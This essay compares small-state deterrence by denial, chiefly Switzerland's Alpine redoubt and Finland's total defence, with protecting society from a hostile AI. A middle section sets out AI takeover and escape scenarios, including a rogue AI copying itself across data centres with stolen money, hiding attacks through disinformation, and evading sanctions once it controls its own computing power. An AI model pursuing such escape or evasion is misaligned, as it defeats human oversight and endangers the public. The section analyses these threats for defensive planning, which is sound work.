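# Deterrence by Denial: Small-State Defence as a Model for Societies That AI Cannot Easily Seize

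## Two ways to deter an attacker

Deterrence is an attempt to prevent an attack by convincing the attacker that it is better off not trying. It takes two main forms. Deterrence by punishment threatens the attacker with harm in return, whether or not the attack succeeds; nuclear retaliation is the standard case. Deterrence by denial aims to convince the attacker that it will probably fail or gain too little. A small state beside a much stronger neighbour usually has to rely on denial, because it cannot retaliate strongly enough to scare the neighbour. Switzerland, Finland, Taiwan and Ukraine have all, at different times, tried to make conquering their territory slow, damaging to the invader and unrewarding. Some AI safety researchers now propose protecting computer systems and physical infrastructure from a hostile AI in a similar way.

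The American political scientist Glenn Snyder named the two forms of deterrence in *Deterrence by denial and punishment* (1959). In 1960 he described denial as having forces that can "block the enemy's military forces from making territorial gains" (quoted in Zilincik and Sweijs, *Beyond deterrence*, 2023). His *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) joined the theories of deterrence and defence. *Grand Strategy* (2025), an explainer from the American think tank Defense Priorities, still gives denial and punishment as the two main types of deterrence.

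Denial is easy to confuse with defence because both may use the same soldiers and walls. *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, by Yamashita, reproduces a passage in which Snyder distinguishes deterrence from defence. He wrote that deterrence works on the enemy's intentions, while defence reduces the enemy's capability to do damage. A fortress defends when it stops an army at the gate, but it deters only if the enemy general hears of it, believes in it and stays at home. A secret minefield can therefore defend a coast without deterring anybody, while a convincing dummy can deter an attacker it could not stop.

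For most of history, the difference between punishment and denial had little practical importance. According to Kirkus Reviews, Snyder argued in his 1961 book that the same weapons served both purposes until the long-range bomber, and then nuclear weapons, separated them. A nuclear missile can destroy an invader's cities without stopping any tanks at the border. Small states without such weapons remain closer to the older situation, in which the forces that deter an invasion also have to fight it. Snyder also did not think the line between the two was absolutely sharp. An army that contests every valley makes the invasion less likely to succeed, and it also punishes the invader by killing its soldiers.

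### The attacker's calculation

A simple formula helps to keep these effects apart. Suppose that an attacker compares what it expects from attacking with what it has if it leaves things alone. It attacks if

pB − C − qP > V

Here p is the attacker's chance of success, B the value of the prize, C the cost of the fighting, q the chance that the defender punishes the attacker afterwards, P the size of that punishment, and V the value to the attacker of leaving things alone. The numbers below are illustrative. If B is 100, p is 0.6, C is 20 and V is 10, with no threat of punishment, the attack is worth 60 − 20 = 40. That is well above the 10 from leaving things alone, so the attacker goes ahead. Each of the other rows changes one thing.

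| Situation | pB | C | qP | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deterrent | 60 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Threat of punishment (q = 0.5, P = 80) | 60 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Stronger defence (p = 0.25) | 25 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| Costlier fighting (C = 55) | 60 | 55 | 0 | 5 |
| Less valuable prize (B = 40) | 24 | 20 | 0 | 4 |

Punishment lowers the value of the attack to 0 and a stronger defence lowers it to 5. Both deter, because both figures are below 10. The last two rows matter most to a state that cannot expect to win. *Deterrence Theory for the Coming Decade*, a US Naval War College report from 1993, says an enemy can be held back by the belief that he would probably fail or that he would lose too much even if he succeeded. The invader in the fourth row still wins six times in ten, but its losses in the fighting are too high. In the fifth row it wins just as often but captures less of value.

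Partial measures also add up. A defence that lowers p only to 0.45, combined with an expected punishment of 20, leaves the attack worth 5. But whether these measures deter an attacker depends on V, which the defender may not control. An attacker that expects its position to get steadily worse in peacetime may put V at −10, and then none of the measures in the table is enough to deter it.

A small chance of a terrible punishment and a large chance of a mild one work differently in practice, although the formula treats them as interchangeable. Yamashita, a Japanese colonel who directs a centre for air and space power studies, draws on Snyder's 1959 monograph to compare punishment with denial. Punishment threatens great damage, but usually with a low probability, because the defender may hesitate to carry out a threat that would bring devastating retaliation on itself. The attacker also finds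 the damage hard to estimate. In the illustration, if the attacker comes to doubt the threat and lowers q from 0.5 to 0.2, the expected punishment falls to 16, the attack is worth 24, and deterrence fails. Denial threatens less damage with a higher probability. A state already under invasion has much less reason to hesitate before fighting back, and the attacker can estimate the damage more easily from public information.

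### Four logics of denial

Denial covers several quite different activities. Zilincik and Sweijs define it as a strategy to frustrate the adversary's military power, and they sort it into four "logics" according to when and where it does so.

Capability elimination removes the means of attack, wherever in the world they are, before the adversary can use them. During the Second World War, for example, Allied commandos raided heavy water plants to sabotage the German nuclear programme.

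Operational paralysis stops an attack already under way from reaching its target. India stationed troops in difficult mountain terrain along its Himalayan border to keep China from gaining territory. This failed to deter China, which attacked in September 1967, but the defence held and the Chinese army withdrew without gaining ground.

Tactical degradation uses fortifications, artillery or air defences to make the fighting itself harder for the attacker. In the Thirty Years' War, for example, Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden was reluctant to attack the fortified position of Albrecht von Wallenstein, who commanded the opposing army.

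Strategic effect reduction aims to make an attack worthless to the attacker even if it succeeds. The Russians devastated their own land ahead of the Swedes in the early eighteenth century and ahead of Napoleon a century later, and neither invader could profit from the ground it took. Such destruction hurts the defender too, so states seldom choose it. Zilincik and Sweijs also include resilience in this category, meaning the ability to keep essential functions going during an attack and to recover afterwards. They add plans for continued resistance under occupation, such as Singapore's "poisoned shrimp" strategy of the 1960s and 1970s.

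In the formula, paralysis and tactical degradation mostly lower p, though hard fighting also raises C. Capability elimination lowers p and, according to Zilincik and Sweijs, imposes costs at least as much as it blocks benefits. Strategic effect reduction lowers B. A small state can seldom destroy weapons inside a great power's territory, so it has to rely mainly on the other three methods.

Zilincik and Sweijs have little faith in such formulas. They think rational choice theory badly misdescribes how people decide, and trace the effect of denial to emotions: despondency when an adversary loses weapons, resignation when its forces get stuck, fear when it expects a hard battle, and disappointment when a success brings it nothing. They also admit that each logic can backfire. An attacker that fears its position will deteriorate may strike sooner, and one whose forces get stuck may become angry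 and more aggressive. Their historical examples suggest what rulers may have felt, and Zilincik and Sweijs call for experiments and case studies to test the idea. The formula is still useful for showing which quantity a measure is meant to change.

Denial has some practical advantages over punishment. Zilincik and Sweijs argue that a state can show its defences in exercises and demonstrations, whereas it is harder to convey a willingness to punish an attacker afterwards. Denial also depends less on attribution, which means finding out who carried out an attack. A state cannot retaliate if it does not know who attacked it, but its defences can still stop an unidentified attacker. If deterrence fails, the state can use the same forces to defend itself, which matters to states that doubt whether a nuclear ally would come to their aid.

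The advantage in signalling shrinks when the defences are invisible. Zilincik and Sweijs note that an adversary may fail to notice concealed defences. Martin Libicki, a specialist in cyberwar, goes further for computer networks, in an argument that Richard Marsh summarises in his Strategic Studies Quarterly review of the 2021 essay collection *Deterrence by Denial*. An attacker can find out whether a network is impenetrable only by trying to penetrate it. It also commits most of its resources while preparing, so its decision to strike depends more on its confidence in its preparations than on the quality of the defence. Libicki concludes that the prospects for deterrence by denial in cyberspace are dim. Marsh answers that attackers in every kind of war face similar uncertainty. Even so, an army can photograph a mountain fortress from the air, while a well-configured server has no comparable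 visible defences.

Zilincik and Sweijs complain that "deterrence by denial" has become an umbrella term for actions and mechanisms that have little in common, from airport security to missile defence. They want planners to state what sort of denial they intend and how it is supposed to influence the adversary. Their own definition is still somewhat too broad, since capability elimination as they describe it includes preventive war, which few people would call deterrence. John Sawyer, another contributor to the 2021 collection, objects that denial lacks the "if you do this, I will do that" form of a threat. Denial instead changes the situation that the attacker already faces.

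A shortage of evidence underlies the dispute over words. A defender can rarely show that its bunkers made an enemy give up an attack. Marsh's review criticises the collection's chapters on Israeli and Japanese missile defence for describing the defences in detail without linking them to any enemy's decision not to attack. Peace after thorough preparation is also weak evidence of deterrence, because the neighbour may never have intended to invade, or may have had other reasons not to.

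### When the attacker is an AI

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that these could be goals no human wants, and that the system need not be conscious to be dangerous. Developers train AI systems to carry out increasingly complex strategic behaviour, which has the same effects whether or not the system is conscious.

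Takeover means that an AI system or group of systems gains control of society's decisive resources against human will. Loss of control is a broader term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response plans on whether people can still regain control. If they can't, the loss is permanent, although it need not end in extinction.

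People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption by AI would have this result, as might happen if AI systems wrecked the power grid and communications. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a slower route, "passive" loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to AI systems because of competition or trust, until the decisions become too complex or opaque to oversee. The comparison with invasion fits takeover best, and it may also fit deliberate disruption. It hardly fits passive loss of control, because people hand over the decisions themselves and there is no attacker to deter.

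The *International AI Safety Report* says that expert opinion varies greatly on how likely any of this is. In February 2026 it judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Deterrence theory becomes relevant only if later systems reach those levels.

If they do, deterrence by punishment may not work. In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) observe that deterrence needs an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh consequences and change its behaviour to avoid punishment. They doubt that an uncontrolled AI would have the incentives this requires, for several reasons that each affect a different part of the formula.

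An AI is software, so it can copy itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an escaped AI that spreads copies of itself across scattered data centres and pays for them with stolen money. Suppose that destroying it completely would be a punishment of 80, as in the earlier example, but that it runs as twenty copies and values each equally. Destroying one copy is then a punishment of 4. With a one-in-two chance of being caught, the expected punishment is 2, and the attack is still worth 38.

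The defender also has to know whom to punish, and anything that makes this harder lowers q. Generous and colleagues warn that AI could enable weapons that are very hard to trace, such as sophisticated cyberattacks or biological agents that take effect long after their release, and that it could spread disinformation to hide the perpetrator. If the attacker is an AI, the defender might first have to work out whether a state, a criminal group or a runaway program was responsible.

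It is also unclear what P could be when the attacker is an AI. Governments fear losing cities, territory, trade and their own hold on power. An AI may care about none of these, and Generous and colleagues expect economic sanctions, legal liability and perhaps even physical force to lose their effect once it can secure its own computing power and energy. Switching it off would be a loss to the AI only if it needed to keep running for some purpose of its own and people could reach every copy.

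*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) supports the opposite view with an economic model of an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI needs zinc, which humans own, and it can either buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, the humans can either accept the loss or spend resources to take the zinc back and punish the AI. If the AI expects them to retaliate, it will buy the zinc, because buying leaves it better off than stealing and being punished. On this argument, even a thoroughly misaligned AI would obey the law out of self-interest.

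The reasoning holds up within its assumptions, but it depends mostly on the assumption that the AI is too weak to evade the sanction, which is false in a takeover. Half of the sanction is also really denial, because once the humans have taken the zinc back, the theft has failed, whatever further penalty they add. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to building arguments that an AI system is safe, rates arguments based on incentives as weak to moderate at best, because they rest on assumptions about an AI's motivations that are hard to justify. It also expects sufficiently superhuman systems to find ways around incentives.

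Denial requires less knowledge of the adversary than punishment does. If a power station is hard to seize, an attacker will probably fail whatever it values. Denial deters an AI only if the AI notices the poor odds and prefers not to try, and an AI that loses little by trying repeatedly may not. But as Snyder's distinction between intentions and capabilities implies, a defence may still stop an AI without changing its intentions. Generous and colleagues recommend preparations of this kind. They propose monitoring, including an isolated machine on which to study rogue AI in realistic conditions. They also want stricter secrecy about defensive methods, which developers now feed to AI systems as training data, and trained teams and resources in place before an AI escapes.

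Much of what people call AI deterrence aims to deter the governments that build or use AI, rather than the AI itself. *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (2021) argues that when criminals or states use artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as a tool, one can deter only the people behind it. The best-known scheme for deterring states comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that races for sole possession of superintelligence threatens its rivals, because it can dominate them if it keeps control of the AI and puts everyone in danger if it loses control. The rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project. They might begin with espionage and covert tampering with training, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and bomb them as a last resort. A government that expects this has less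 reason to start the race.

Hendrycks and colleagues model MAIM on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War nuclear standoff, which was deterrence by punishment. The comparison is a little misleading, because MAIM mainly deters a government by lowering the chance that its AI project will work. That makes it closer to denial through capability elimination. It involves retaliation in the nuclear sense only where rivals threaten assets unrelated to AI. MAIM also requires large AI data centres to stay vulnerable, and Hendrycks and colleagues favour agreements not to fortify them, whereas a small state that digs bunkers is trying to make itself less vulnerable.

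The scheme applies to governments that can read a warning and act on it. Hendrycks and colleagues consider terrorists and some other groups less predictable, so they propose limiting these groups' capabilities rather than influencing their intentions, by keeping advanced AI chips and the most dangerous AI models out of their hands. They expect MAIM to prevent many cases of loss of control, but it does so by discouraging states from building the AI. If a single powerful system did get loose, they write, people might never regain control of it.

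## Switzerland's Alpine redoubt, 1940–1945

When war began in September 1939, Switzerland was neutral, mobilised and badly armed. It had only 24 tanks, in three companies of eight, and some of its artillery dated from the previous century. It could not punish Germany for invading, so it had to persuade Germany that an invasion would not be worthwhile.

The Swiss call this policy dissuasion, meaning preventing war through readiness and strong territorial defence. Swiss commanders did not yet commonly use the word in 1940, but Wegmueller (1994), in *Civil-military relations in low-intensity conflict*, finds the idea in many of their letters and staff papers. Wegmueller, a Swiss colonel, wrote it as a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School. He names two conditions for dissuasion. The attacker must expect heavy losses for whatever it might gain, and must believe the defender is practically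 certain to inflict them. If either condition is missing, he argues, dissuasion is badly weakened or fails. He also thinks dissuasion needs support from outside the army, including a strong public desire for independence, a working economy and social cohesion.

### From the Limmat Line to the mountains

On 30 August 1939 the Swiss parliament elected Henri Guisan as General, a rank that exists only in emergencies and carries command of the whole army. Guisan's forces first dug in along the Limmat Line in northern Switzerland. Lieutenant General Miescher, who commanded one of the army corps there, wanted to fortify the area so strongly that nobody would attack it. He feared the economic and psychological effects of losing a sixth of the country's territory and a third of its people.

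The Limmat Line depended on help from France. Guisan secretly prepared an agreement under which French troops would enter Switzerland if Germany attacked. According to *Neutral Switzerland, Summer 1940* (Farquet, 2022), the Swiss could probably have held out for about two days before the French arrived, but not for much longer.

In June 1940 this plan collapsed. Italy entered the war on 10 June, and France signed an armistice with Germany on 22 June. The Axis powers now surrounded Switzerland except for a gap near Geneva that led to unoccupied France.

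Colonel Adolf Germann had studied whether the army could fall back to the Alps if the Germans broke through. He concluded that it could not withdraw enough men once the fighting had begun. It could either stay on the Limmat Line with no way to retreat or put a strong force in the mountains beforehand. The corps commanders argued about this on 22 June and again on 6 July. On 12 July Guisan told the minister of defence that he had chosen the mountains. He announced the strategy, which became known as the National Redoubt (*Réduit national*), on 25 July at the Rütli, a meadow near Lake Lucerne where, according to legend, the Swiss Confederation was founded.

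Meanwhile, most of the army was going home. The number of men in service fell from about 450,000 to 150,000 between July and October 1940, according to *Switzerland, National Socialism and the Second World War* (2002), the final report of the Independent Commission of Experts (the Bergier Commission), which the Swiss authorities appointed in 1996. Most of the remaining troops moved to the Alps and their foothills, where they began building defences, but in the summer of 1940 the redoubt was still mostly a plan. By the end of 1942 the government had spent some 550 million francs on fortifications at the frontiers and inland.

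### A long fight for broken railways

If Germany invaded, frontier troops and other forces in the lowlands would delay its army. The main Swiss force would already be in the Alps, where it would fight a long defensive battle and then a guerrilla war. The Swiss would also destroy the railway lines and tunnels through the mountains so thoroughly that Germany could not repair them in the foreseeable future. Germany would win the lowlands but would still have to fight in the Alps, and it would lose the routes it most wanted.

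Major General Jakob Huber, the chief of the general staff, reasoned in July 1940 that Germany would spare Switzerland only if the German general staff expected a long and difficult fight that would create a new source of instability in the middle of Europe. Guisan repeated this almost word for word when he explained his decision to the minister.

The tunnels mattered because Italy produced only about a fifth of the coal it needed. Before the war, most of its imported coal came by sea. The British blockade forced this coal onto the railways, and much of the traffic went through the Gotthard and Simplon tunnels. The Independent Commission of Experts gives the following figures.

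| Year | Coal carried to Italy through Switzerland (million tons) | Share of Italy's coal imports |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 1.4 | 12% |
| 1939 | 1.8 | 17% |
| 1940 | 4.8 | 35% |
| 1941 | 5.8 | 51% |
| 1942 | 5.1 | 48% |
| 1943 | 3.3 | 54% |
| 1944 | 2.5 | 62% |

Up to thirty trains a day went through the Gotthard tunnel and about twelve through the Simplon. Germany could also use the Brenner route through Austria, which carried most of its weapons exports to Italy, so losing the Swiss tunnels would have been very damaging but not necessarily fatal.

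The threat to destroy the railways worked together with the daily running of the coal trains. In the formula introduced earlier, demolition lowers B, the value of the prize, while peaceful transit raises V, the value to Germany of leaving Switzerland alone. Suppose that Germany has a 90% chance of conquering the country, that it would lose 20 in the fighting, and that the prize is worth 100 with the railways intact but 40 without them. An attack is then worth 90 − 20 = 70 if the railways survive and 36 − 20 = 16 if the Swiss blow them up. With a V of 10, Germany would attack even if it expected the railways to be destroyed. If peaceful transit raises V to 30, Germany does better to stay out, unless it can capture the railways intact.

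The threat also had to stay conditional on an invasion. Closing the tunnels in peacetime would have given Germany a reason to attack, as Hans Richard Hemmen, who led the German side in trade negotiations, said at the end of June 1940. The Independent Commission of Experts found that Switzerland never used coal transit as a bargaining chip in economic negotiations, partly because it feared a conflict with Germany. A threat to destroy the tunnels during an invasion was more credible, because by then Switzerland would have had much less to lose.

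### "Mountains and glaciers"

Some of Guisan's commanders thought the redoubt was a mistake. Lieutenant General Prisi, who led the Second Army Corps, objected that there was no point in defending "mountains and glaciers" while handing over the Central Plains, where most of the people and much of the economy were. He said that giving away three-quarters of Switzerland would defend the army rather than the nation, making the army an end in itself.

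Younger officers said much the same when Guisan asked them in 1941 for ideas about military reform. Some wanted a mobile army that could fight in the plains. They complained that the redoubt sacrificed many of the frontier troops, made mobilisation difficult and offered no chance of destroying the enemy. Captain Züblin saw no sense in surrendering valuable land just to make the Alpine crossings harder to reach. Captain Alfred Ernst disagreed. He thought Switzerland had no chance of beating a stronger enemy in any case and should fight from a network of strongholds to gain time and wear the invader down.

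In June 1942 Guisan told one of his corps commanders that defeat was practically inevitable if a major power attacked with enough force. The army's purpose was to make an attack look so difficult that the enemy would decide it was not worth the means and sacrifices it would require. This answers much of Prisi's criticism, because a redoubt that prevented an invasion would save the plains too, which an army stationed there might fail to do.

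The British field marshal Bernard Montgomery raised a more difficult objection. He reportedly called the redoubt "impracticable nonsense" because German terror in the plains, where the soldiers' families lived, could quickly have broken the morale of the troops in the mountains. Guisan's argument about preventing war does not answer this objection, because weak morale would also undermine the second condition of dissuasion. If the Germans expected the soldiers to give up once their families were in danger, they would also expect lower losses, and the redoubt would deter them less. Wegmueller shares the doubt about morale, although he thinks Prisi overlooked the redoubt's purpose of deterring an attack.

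Some evidence supported this worry even without an invasion. An army report of 13 August 1940 found that 75% of the troops no longer believed they would receive the order to fight if Germany attacked. Guisan had to convince his own soldiers, as well as the enemy, that the army would fight. He later refused some changes to the redoubt that he considered tactically sensible, because constant reassignments might make the army's leaders look unsure of themselves.

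### The cost of staying ready

Switzerland had a militia, so its soldiers were also its farmers, factory workers and clerks. Wegmueller cites an estimate that mobilisation took about 80% of men between 20 and 50. The country could manage this for a few weeks, but not for the almost six years that the war lasted.

Food was the most serious difficulty. Before the war, Switzerland produced only about half the calories it needed, and imports kept shrinking. In November 1940 the government launched the Wahlen Plan, named after the agricultural official Friedrich Traugott Wahlen, to turn pasture into cropland. The cultivated area roughly doubled, from about 180,000 hectares to 360,000 in 1943. Each extra hectare needed about 50 days of labour a year, and the weather limited field work to about 150 days. The plan therefore required some 58,000 more full-time workers, but the army had first claim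 on many of the men who could have done the work.

The army and farmers haggled over leave for years. Farmers complained that officers held exercises in good harvest weather. One company commander told his men that he didn't give a damn about the Wahlen Plan, and his canton complained to the Ministry of Defence. An official inquiry in about sixty communities in early 1943 found that if the whole army mobilised again, the people left behind might not even be able to milk the cows.

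The deterrent weakened as the army released men. In December 1941 Guisan assured the government that foreigners knew how heavily Switzerland guarded its Alpine railways, but only the cavalry and four reinforced infantry regiments were then on duty. Between April and September 1943, at times no regiments were available to guard the Alpine railway crossings. By the end of February 1945 only 65,000 to 70,000 men were still in service.

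The defence increasingly depended on calling soldiers back in time, and Wegmueller calls mobilisation its Achilles heel. Guisan wanted large exercises to practise mobilising. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, objected that each exercise cost a million francs per division, interfered with spring planting and gave German spies a chance to learn the plans. It also rated the danger of invasion lower than Guisan did. Wegmueller concludes that readiness at times fell to a merely symbolic level.

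Wegmueller blames the structure of the army more than either side in these quarrels. Both the Limmat Line and the redoubt needed large numbers of men, because the Swiss lacked modern weapons and could not fight a war of movement. But the country also had to feed itself, keep its factories running and stay ready for an attack whose date it did not know. By 1945 Guisan's minimum was two combat-ready divisions, which Wegmueller thinks was probably as much as Switzerland could sustain for long.

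### Why Germany did not invade

Switzerland was not invaded, and after the war many Swiss people credited the redoubt. The evidence that it prevented an invasion is weak, mainly because of the timing.

Germany had no reason to invade Switzerland before France fell. The Jura and the Alps made Switzerland a poor route around the Maginot Line, France's chain of border fortifications, and German war plans did not involve Swiss territory. Hitler told a League of Nations official in August 1939 that neutral Switzerland "covers my flank".

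German staff officers began serious planning for an invasion of Switzerland on 25 June 1940. By 17 October they had drafted eight plans, generally known as Operation Tannenbaum, and they stopped work on them in November. In six of the plans, they estimated that 9 to 11.5 divisions would be enough. Hitler apparently did not rule out dismantling Switzerland, but at the end of June he seems to have rejected an immediate attack.

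The redoubt was weakest in this period. Farquet points out that it was not yet operational in the summer of 1940, and that German planners did not see the Swiss army as a serious obstacle and thought a siege could crush resistance in the Alps. A Wehrmacht study of October 1940 even assumed that the Swiss would surrender quickly, although the Independent Commission of Experts thinks this may well have been wrong. So neither of the two conditions of dissuasion was securely in place when Germany was drawing up its plans.

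Later German assessments were more respectful. According to a German army handbook of September 1942, the Swiss could resist seriously at the frontier and hold the redoubt for a long time, and their resolve to defend their neutrality was "indisputable". By then Germany was fighting in the Soviet Union, and it had dropped the Tannenbaum plans almost two years earlier. The handbook shows that the redoubt could have helped deter a later attack, but there is no sign that Germany was about to launch one.

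Farquet goes further and argues that the redoubt was partly meant to appease Germany. It let Switzerland send two-thirds of its soldiers home, which Germany wanted, while claiming to strengthen its resistance. Guisan gave defiant speeches in public, but in private he proposed closer cultural ties with Germany and supported press censorship. This argument usefully corrects the heroic version but is a little one-sided. The staff papers that Wegmueller quotes show officers thinking hard about how to make an invasion damaging to the invader, and they could want this while also hoping to calm Germany. His sources are better evidence of Swiss intentions than of what Germany believed.

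#### The tunnels

The evidence for the threat to the tunnels is better. Ernst von Weizsäcker, the senior official in the German foreign ministry, wrote to his minister on 8 October 1940, while Tannenbaum was still under way, that the Swiss could not seriously resist an attack but would probably blow up the Gotthard and Simplon tunnels. The French ambassador in Bern had reported in August that the Swiss were determined to do so and that Germany must know this.

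Weizsäcker's letter shows that he believed what the Swiss wanted Germany to believe, but it does not prove that the threat stopped an invasion. He was one adviser, and he also worried that Italy wanted Swiss territory far north of the Alps. The Swiss did not complete their demolition scheme until 1942, so in 1940 their preparations did not yet fully justify his belief.

#### Trade, gold and credit

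Another explanation is that Switzerland made itself too useful to conquer. On 9 August 1940 it signed an economic agreement with Germany that restricted Swiss trade with Britain and ended arms exports there. The agreement also gave Germany 124 million francs in new state credit, mainly to buy war materials, and the total credit rose to 850 million in 1941. Swiss power stations also supplied electricity to southern Germany, where the aluminium industry made metal for aircraft. Heinrich Homberger, the director of Switzerland's main business federation, said in March 1941 that Germany was interested in Switzerland only "as a free and willing partner".

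Gold is the best-known part of this argument, but it explains very little about 1940. The German central bank sold large amounts of gold, much of it looted, to the Swiss National Bank for francs it could spend in other countries. However, Farquet finds that Germany sold no gold to Switzerland between June and October 1940 and that the large transactions with the National Bank only started in autumn 1941. A German central banker reportedly said in November 1940 that Switzerland's free currency was a reason to leave the country alone. Farquet gives this little weight because the remark is second-hand and came after the most dangerous months.

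The August trade agreement has a similar problem. German officers drafted new invasion plans on 8 and 12 August, just before and just after the signing. The agreement may have made Germany less hostile, but it did not end the planning. Trade could have mattered more from 1941 onwards, when an invasion would have disrupted arms deliveries, credit and gold sales as well as coal. Farquet notes that the Independent Commission of Experts left the question of economic deterrence unresolved.

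#### Germany's other priorities

The simplest explanation for why Germany never invaded Switzerland is that it had higher priorities. After defeating France, Germany turned to the planned invasion of Britain and then to the Soviet Union, and Switzerland stood in the way of neither. Occupying the Swiss mountains would have tied down troops for little military benefit.

Italy was also reluctant. Mussolini despised Switzerland and called it an anachronism in 1941, but he probably preferred a small neutral neighbour to a longer border with Germany. The German plans from August onwards counted on Italian participation, and the two allies would have had to agree on how to divide the country.

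Farquet gives these outside factors the most weight and treats the preservation of transit as Switzerland's strongest bargaining advantage. His argument is persuasive for 1940, the year he studies. Germany's other campaigns left it little reason to attack, and the tunnels gave it another reason not to. The redoubt probably made the threat to the tunnels more believable by putting the remaining troops near them, but it is hard to show that Germany feared the mountain battle itself. The Swiss Federal Archives' *Memories of active service and réduit* notes that experts still disagree about whether Germany intended to attack and why it did not.

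### Germany's imaginary redoubt

Towards the end of the war, the Allies worried about a German redoubt in the Alps, where Nazi forces might make a last stand. Wegmueller observes that this redoubt existed only in the fears of the Allied high command but still had a noticeable dissuasive effect.

The German case also shows the limits of a bluff. The rumours influenced Allied planning, but Allied troops still occupied the German and Austrian Alps in the last weeks of the war. The Allies were already committed to Germany's complete defeat, so the prospect of a harder campaign in the mountains could change how they fought but not make them stop. Hitler had no comparable commitment to conquering Switzerland in 1940.

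### Shelters and mined bridges after the war

The redoubt became a national symbol after 1945, and the Swiss kept preparing for invasion during the Cold War. The army built explosives into bridges, tunnels and roads so that it could destroy them at short notice. It has since removed the charges from many of them, including bridges across the Rhine to Germany. These structures would now take longer to demolish, but people nearby no longer live with the risk of an accidental explosion.

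The shelters have lasted better. A federal law of 1963 required them in new homes, and in the mid-2020s Switzerland still had roughly nine million shelter places, about one for every resident. They partly make up for a weakness of the wartime strategy, which left most civilians exposed in the plains while the army withdrew to the mountains. A shelter can protect a family from bombs or fallout for a while, but it would do much less against the danger Montgomery had in mind, an occupying army that threatens civilians to make the soldiers surrender.

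## Finland's total defence and comprehensive security

Finland, unlike Switzerland, had to use its defences against an invasion. On 30 November 1939 the Soviet Union attacked Finland, a neutral country of about 3.7 million people, and began the Winter War.

### The Winter War, 1939–1940

In the autumn of 1939 the Finnish border was only about 30 kilometres from Leningrad. Stalin wanted to move it further away and to lease a naval base at Hanko, on Finland's south coast. He offered a larger but much emptier area further north in exchange. Finland refused. Boris Shaposhnikov, the chief of the Soviet general staff, had warned that a war would be hard, but Stalin preferred a plan from the Leningrad military district, which promised victory within weeks. At the start of the war Moscow set up a puppet government of Finnish communists, which suggests that it expected to control the whole country.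 Historians still disagree about how much of Finland Stalin meant to keep.

Moscow also had some reason to expect a divided enemy, because Finns had fought a civil war in 1918 in which the Bolsheviks supported the losing Red side. But former Reds and Whites united against the invasion, according to *Separation and immersion* (van Vark, 2025), a doctoral thesis on the role of armed forces in northern European democracies.

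The Finns had called up their reservists in October, under the name of extra refresher training, so most of the army was already in position. On the Karelian Isthmus, between the Gulf of Finland and Lake Ladoga, the army held a line of trenches and bunkers and stopped the first Soviet assaults in December. Further north, the Soviet divisions had to advance through deep snow along a few forest roads, in columns many kilometres long. Finnish ski troops split the columns and attacked each part separately, destroying most of two Soviet divisions around the village of Suomussalmi.

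In February 1940 the Red Army attacked the isthmus again with far more artillery and broke through. The cold now helped the Soviets too, because they could cross the frozen sea near the city of Viipuri. With its army close to exhaustion, Finland signed a peace treaty on 12 March. It gave up about a tenth of its territory, including Viipuri, and more than 400,000 people had to leave their homes. About 26,000 Finns had died. According to Russian archival figures published in the 1990s, about 127,000 Soviet troops were dead or missing, and some estimates are higher.

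The prospect of Finnish resistance failed to deter the Soviet attack, largely because Stalin underestimated how hard the fighting would be until the war had started. But the resistance did limit what the Soviet Union gained. The Soviets abandoned their puppet government and settled for a new border, partly because the fighting had gone so badly and partly because Britain and France were planning to send troops.

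Finland still lost more land than Stalin had asked for in the autumn, but accepting his offer might not have kept the country independent. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following summer.

### Reassuring Moscow

In June 1941 Finland joined Germany's war against the Soviet Union, mainly to recover the lost land. The Continuation War, as Finns call it, ended with an armistice in September 1944. Finland kept its independence but ceded territory, paid heavy reparations and in 1948 signed a Treaty of Friendship, Cooperation and Assistance with Moscow. Paasonen and Widlund (2026) note in *The Legal Foundations of Finland's Model of Comprehensive Security* that people often describe the resulting policy as "pro-Soviet neutrality".

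In the treaty, Finland promised to fight off any attack that Germany or its allies made through Finnish territory, with Soviet help if necessary. This answered Moscow's main argument from 1939, that an enemy could reach Leningrad through Finland. The Finnish army therefore both increased the losses the Soviet Union could expect from an invasion and reassured it that no one else could easily use Finland as a route. Such reassurance makes peace more valuable to the attacker (V in the earlier formula), much as the coal trains did in Switzerland's case.

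The policy is better known abroad as Finlandisation. Szymański's *New Ideas for Total Defence* (2020), a study from the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, describes how it worked under Urho Kekkonen, president from 1956 to 1982. Finland respected Soviet interests in foreign and security policy, and in return it kept a market economy and competing political parties. But the Finns did not publicly debate the Soviet threat, and leading politicians sought the Kremlin's support against their rivals at home. From 1964, official documents also avoided the term "total defence", which means preparing the whole society, civilian and military, to resist an attack.

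Finland kept building such a system anyway. By 1975 it planned to mobilise 700,000 troops, about 15% of the population, organised to fight across the whole country and trained partly in guerrilla warfare. In 1958 it began building shelters for almost half its people. The Soviet Union had strategic bases nearby on the Kola Peninsula, and Finnish leaders assumed that a world war would bring nuclear strikes on Finland.

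#### Did the army keep Finland independent?

The best evidence for the army's value comes from the Second World War. In June 1944 Moscow demanded that Finland capitulate. The Finns then stopped a large Soviet offensive, and in September Moscow accepted an armistice without occupying the country. The Soviet annexation of the Baltic states suggests what might have happened if Finland had not resisted.

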